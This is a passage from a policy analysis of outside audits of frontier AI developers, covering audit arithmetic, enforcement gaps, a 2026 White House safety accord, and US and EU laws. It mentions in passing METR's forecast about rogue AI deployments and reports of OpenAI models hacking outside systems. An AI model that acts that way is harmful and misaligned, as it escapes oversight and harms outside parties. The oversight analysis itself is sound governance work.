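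A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed, and readers cannot know whether a fifth withdrew. Announcing the participants at the start would remedy this, as it would for vetoed reviews.

METR acknowledged other compromises. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It noted a company's redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step toward a replicable model, but wanted clearer disclosure standards next time.

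METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It had predicted that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months. A second round could test that forecast only if METR used the same definition of "robust" or explained how the definition had changed.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose a company has a standing fault, such as a monitoring system that skips one type of AI agent, and each audit has a 30% chance of catching it. If the misses are independent, the chance that three audits all miss it is 0.7³, or about 34%, so three audits have about a 66% chance of catching it at least once. Five audits have about an 83% chance. In general, *k* independent audits that each have a chance *p* of catching a fault will catch it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

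The misses are rarely independent, because an auditor that returns with the same checklist, staff and company-supplied data will tend to miss the same things. Suppose the audit can never detect 40% of standing faults and has a 50% chance per round of catching each of the others. The first round still catches 30% of all faults on average, but later rounds catch far fewer.

| Rounds | Faults caught if misses are independent | Faults caught if the method is blind to 40% |
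|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

An auditor can't easily tell which column describes its audit. With 100 standing faults, the first three rounds would find about 30, 21 and 15 new ones if misses were independent, and about 30, 15 and 8 if the method had the blind spot. The number falls in both cases, so the decline alone doesn't show that the company is running out of faults. In the second case, 40 faults would remain undetected after any number of rounds.

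How often the auditor returns matters too. EU law requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, so the fifth round comes four years after the first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly. If each report counted as a full round, the fifth would come within a year of the first.

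Even quarterly rounds help mainly with faults that persist from one model to the next, such as gaps in security or in how a company makes decisions.

The 30% in this example is invented, but an auditor could estimate its own figure by planting faults. A trusted employee could add 20 fake release records, each missing a required signature, to a copy of the company's files. If the auditors found six of them, their estimated catch rate would be 30%. With only 20 records, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which would put the chance of catching such a fault within three independent rounds between about 32% and 90%. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

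Finding a blind spot requires changing something between rounds. The company could bring in a different auditor, or the same auditor could use a new source of data, such as electricity records instead of the company's list of training runs. Publishing the method helps because an outsider may notice what it leaves out. But if every auditor adopts the same published method, they will all share its blind spots. A sensible compromise would be to keep most of each round the same, so that results can be compared, and spend perhaps a fifth of the time on methods not yet tried at that company.

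## Audits without enforcement powers

An auditor can find a serious problem and still have no way to make the company fix it. None of the private evaluators working with frontier developers in December 2026 can force a company to open its records, correct a fault, pay a fine or hold back a model.

Auditors in older fields mostly lack enforcement powers too. An accountant who finds false accounts can refuse to approve them or resign, but only a regulator or a court can punish the company. The refusal matters because the law requires listed companies to file audited accounts. An AI auditor's influence likewise depends on whether anyone with power over the developer has to respond to its findings.

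### What the missing powers do to the audit

An auditor that can't compel access depends on the company's goodwill, so it may drop requests it expects the company to refuse. If the company does refuse, as when Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on how it divided its computing power, the auditor can only report the gap, while a body with a legal right to the records could insist on seeing them.

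An auditor who cannot order a correction must rely on managers to accept the recommendation, and so has a reason to propose a cheap fix instead of an adequate one. The fault may still be there in the next audit, when the auditor has to spend time on it again.

Penalties for false answers make a company's answers better evidence. A manager who risks a large fine has a reason to check the facts before answering. If the only risk is embarrassment, the auditor has to verify more of the answers itself.

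The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a company would save $50 million by hiding a problem and launching a model on time, and the audit has a 20% chance of finding the problem. Ignoring damage to its reputation, the company gains on average by hiding the problem unless the fine exceeds $250 million, since 20% of $250 million is $50 million. If a better audit had a 50% chance of finding the problem, a fine above $100 million would be enough.

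If an auditor can't stop a release, its report may arrive after the launch, when customers already rely on the model. The auditor may also get less time with the model, because the company can launch without waiting for the result.

An auditor who can't block a product has some advantages. Staff may speak more openly to the auditor, who can give a frank opinion without having to make a decision worth billions of dollars. These are good reasons to let the auditor report and have a regulator decide, but they don't help much if there is no regulator.

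### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX in December. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

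- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company deals with them.

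This structure is sensible, and large companies already use something like it for their finances. The fourth layer is particularly useful to an auditor because it provides a route to the board that bypasses the executives who want to launch the product.

The auditor assesses controls that the company designs. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

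The Accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, began work in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force met with the six companies on December 3, and that evening the White House published deadlines on X, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

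| Date | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

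No date is set for finishing an audit, and there is no penalty for missing any of the deadlines.

A company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. The company could have the auditor help write them, but the auditor would then be judging its own work.

The board committee may also have very little to review. An auditor hired on December 31 would have 31 days before the committee's target date, which is short even for an AAL-1 audit. Most committees will probably meet without a finished audit unless the company had already started one.

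The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet. For the minimum standards, the statement says the signatories "committed". A company whose committee met in March would therefore not have broken a commitment, although it would have missed its aim.

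The statement also describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", whereas under the Accord, the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work. A firm that tests each new model might fit the statement's description without examining the controls.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the new controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined. He also reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. This may be efficient, but it lets the companies agree on a common position before the government hears from any of them.

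The published dates do not clearly require a new auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators on their premises, and the Accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so both companies could plausibly meet the December deadline by naming an existing partner. A company that has had little outside scrutiny will probably have to do more to meet it.

### Objections to the Accord, and the case for it

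Desai objects that the Accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, and gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped design. Desai also asks what would happen if a developer disputed a serious finding or pressed the auditor to narrow the audit's scope. The Accord has no procedure for either situation. An auditor pressed to narrow the scope could complain to the board committee, but the committee would have to decide whether to listen.

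Her proposed remedy deserves more caution than her diagnosis because her firm, Schellman, sells this kind of assurance. Rules on minimum qualifications would favor firms that are already accredited and might exclude research groups that aren't. She also wants assurance to be practical for smaller developers. That is reasonable, but it would bring firms like hers more customers. The same caution applies to the evaluators and institutes that call for more auditing and would carry it out.

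The signatories disagree about how much the Accord achieves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the Accord could reduce the chance of a law by making one seem unnecessary.

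The main enforcer of a morally binding promise is the president who extracted it, and his interests are mixed. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. He and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A regulator with a legal duty to act would be more dependable, though these facts don't show that the administration would overlook a missed deadline.

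Speed is the best argument for the Accord. Its deadline for hiring auditors was 93 days after the signing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte, would give large developers a year after enactment to hire an auditor. Even if it had been enacted on July 22, 2026, the date on the draft, the deadline would have been July 2027. The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act appeared two years after it entered into force in November 2022.

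This comparison slightly favors the Accord, because hiring an auditor takes much less time than publishing a finished audit. But early experience with voluntary audits should also help lawmakers. There is no settled method for auditing a frontier developer, and a law written now might lock in a poor one for years. A voluntary scheme is easier to correct after a bad first round.

A voluntary promise can also have some legal force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, as it did against Facebook. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could face a similar case. It would run much less risk if it commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

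The defense of voluntary terms therefore seems sound for the first few months but weaker after that. By February 2027 anyone will be able to check whether each company has named its auditor, published the audit's scope and given a date for the report.

### Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act

Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee that many are done. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Since July 2023, employers using these tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

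Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool does. A company that thinks its managers make the decisions can choose to publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

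The city did little to detect non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the agency.

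Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law because rejected applicants often don't know that software screened them, and a missing notice makes them less likely to find out.

The penalties are also small, from $500 to $1,500 per violation. Each day of use counts separately, so using one unaudited tool every day for a year might cost about $550,000. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If an audit showed that a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool without violating that law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

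Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act have much more legal force. The act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to data and premises, and the auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The company sends the audit report and its response to the regulator and later publishes both.

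The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €3 billion.

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine for breaking the Digital Services Act. X's blue checkmarks misled users because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. X's public advertising archive was inadequate, and the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

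The Commission raised these matters publicly before the first audit reports under the Act came out. It opened its case in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings on all three points in July 2024. The audit reports, including X's, were published more than four months later, in November.

The case is much stronger evidence for the value of a regulator with its own investigators than for the value of audits. The audits are still useful, because they cover dozens of obligations each year and the Commission can investigate only a few. The case also shows that even a strong regulator can be slow. The fine came nearly 17 months after the preliminary findings, and a frontier developer might release half a dozen models in that time.

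| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer, in practice | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| How the regulator learns of a problem | Mainly complaints | Audits, its own investigations and complaints |
| After a bad audit | Publication | A written response within a month, and possibly an investigation |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation | 6% of worldwide turnover |

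The first row may matter most for AI. The Accord's signatories are known by name, but a law that let developers decide whether their own models were "frontier" could fail in the same way as New York's.

### What AI laws require

No AI-specific law in force in December 2026 clearly required a frontier developer to undergo a yearly outside audit. Some of these laws made outside testing more likely or required companies to disclose how much of it they did.

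The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers may do the testing themselves. The Commission can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two exceptions. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a company avoid independent testing by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.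 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that hardly used outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar.

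| Measure | Outside assessment | Maximum penalty | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No regular outside audit; the Commission can commission evaluations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own | Voluntary |
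| California SB 53 | Disclosure of how the company uses third parties | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day | A bill |

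The FRONTIER Act would go much further than the others. It would require a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would have a right to access the developer's records, staff and systems, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result.

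Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, including those for models used only internally, and report at least every six months. The bill therefore requires both what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review and what they call an adequacy review.

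Some of its provisions would fix problems that have already appeared in voluntary audits:

- The assessor would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first.
- Officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Commerce Department could read the full report and rule on the dispute within 30 days.
- If new information made an earlier favorable finding invalid, the assessor would have seven days to report this.
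- If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The assessor itself couldn't order changes. It would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The assessor would then give an opinion on whether those steps were adequate. The bill lists failing to send the company's response as a violation, but not rejecting the recommendation. Except in an emergency, a company could apparently respond on time and leave the fault in place, though the government would know about it.

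The standard would also be very hard to apply. Under it, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Two competent assessors could disagree enormously about both the benefits and the risk.

An assessor could lose its license if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give it a reason to be strict, but also a reason to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which could obscure the important ones. It would be largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Its main worry would therefore be losing its license, so a great deal would depend on how well the Commerce Department supervised it.

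In the earlier example, hiding a problem saved $50 million and the audit had a 20% chance of catching it. With the penalty of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 250 days before the fine removed the incentive to hide the problem.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How findings act without force

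A finding can still change what a company does if it reaches someone who has power over the company for another reason.

The board of directors has the most direct power, because it can delay a release or replace the chief executive. It also needs the auditor's information. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reports to a board committee can give such warnings to directors without going through the executives. But directors can't always use their formal power effectively. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

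Investors can withhold money or sell their shares, but they care about a safety finding mainly if it threatens profits. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A general warning like this protects the company from complaints that it hid the danger, but gives investors little reason to act. They would probably respond more strongly to a specific finding, such as a weakness that might force the company to withdraw its main product.

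Insurers could give companies a reason to act on audits, because they can charge more for a risk or refuse to cover it. A company that could lower its premium by fixing a fault would have a financial reason to fix it. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, were seeking permission from US regulators to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, which would remove their need for audits of those risks.

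Large buyers can write audit conditions into their contracts, such as requiring the developer to tell them within a week if an audit finding no longer holds. Governments are especially well placed to do this, because they buy a lot and can make the same demand of every supplier. A single hospital or school has little bargaining power with a frontier developer. Buyers are likely to press for fixes to problems that affect them, such as data leaks, and have less reason to press a developer about models that only its own staff use.

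If an auditor warned a company about a fault that later injured someone, the injured person's lawyers could use the audit report in court as evidence that the company knew. This gives managers a strong reason to act on written warnings, but also a reason to keep warnings out of writing, or to have lawyers commission the audit so that the company can try to keep it confidential. An auditor should therefore settle before starting that it will issue a written report and who will receive it.

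Prosecutors may add some pressure on developers to accept audits. On December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department issued guidance on how it will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), the official Stephen Weiss named "welcoming independent testing" among the practices that help protect Americans. The guidance concerns compliance with existing law and sets no technical standard. Because a good compliance program can count in a company's favor when prosecutors decide how to handle a crime, the guidance might make the company's lawyers more willing to let auditors in. This helps only where there is a crime to investigate, and much dangerous AI development is legal.

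The press can reach all of these people at once, and voters too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Journalists can make much more use of a clear finding than a heavily redacted one. Incidents also attract more attention than audits. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, and in the cases Mascellino lists, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had themselves disclosed the incidents.

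Informal pressure works best when the finding is specific and public, the fix is affordable, and the people who hear about the finding lose something if the company does nothing. It works badly when the danger is uncertain and would mostly harm people who have no dealings with the company. Losing control of AI is one such danger, so informal pressure may be weakest for the most serious findings.

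### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

On November 5, 2026, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing alone does not show that the audit forced the announcement.

Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. This was a legitimate way to meet the threshold, because expected progress counts toward it. But METR's finding was about existing models, and Anthropic did not concede it.

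METR's reports may still have influenced the decision. They gave investors and journalists an outside estimate to compare with the company's own statements, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent. Other explanations are also plausible, and several could be true at once. Anthropic had warned investors a few days earlier that this might be imminent, so it was already considering the question. It released new models on November 9. Its lawyers may also have wanted the filing updated regardless of METR's reports, because a company preparing to sell shares has a legal duty to disclose important facts.

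Dated drafts of the filing and records of the internal discussion might distinguish between these explanations, which the order of events can't do. METR's staff at Anthropic could ask to see them. If the records showed that METR's work had changed the company's mind, they would be much better evidence for voluntary auditing than a five-day interval.
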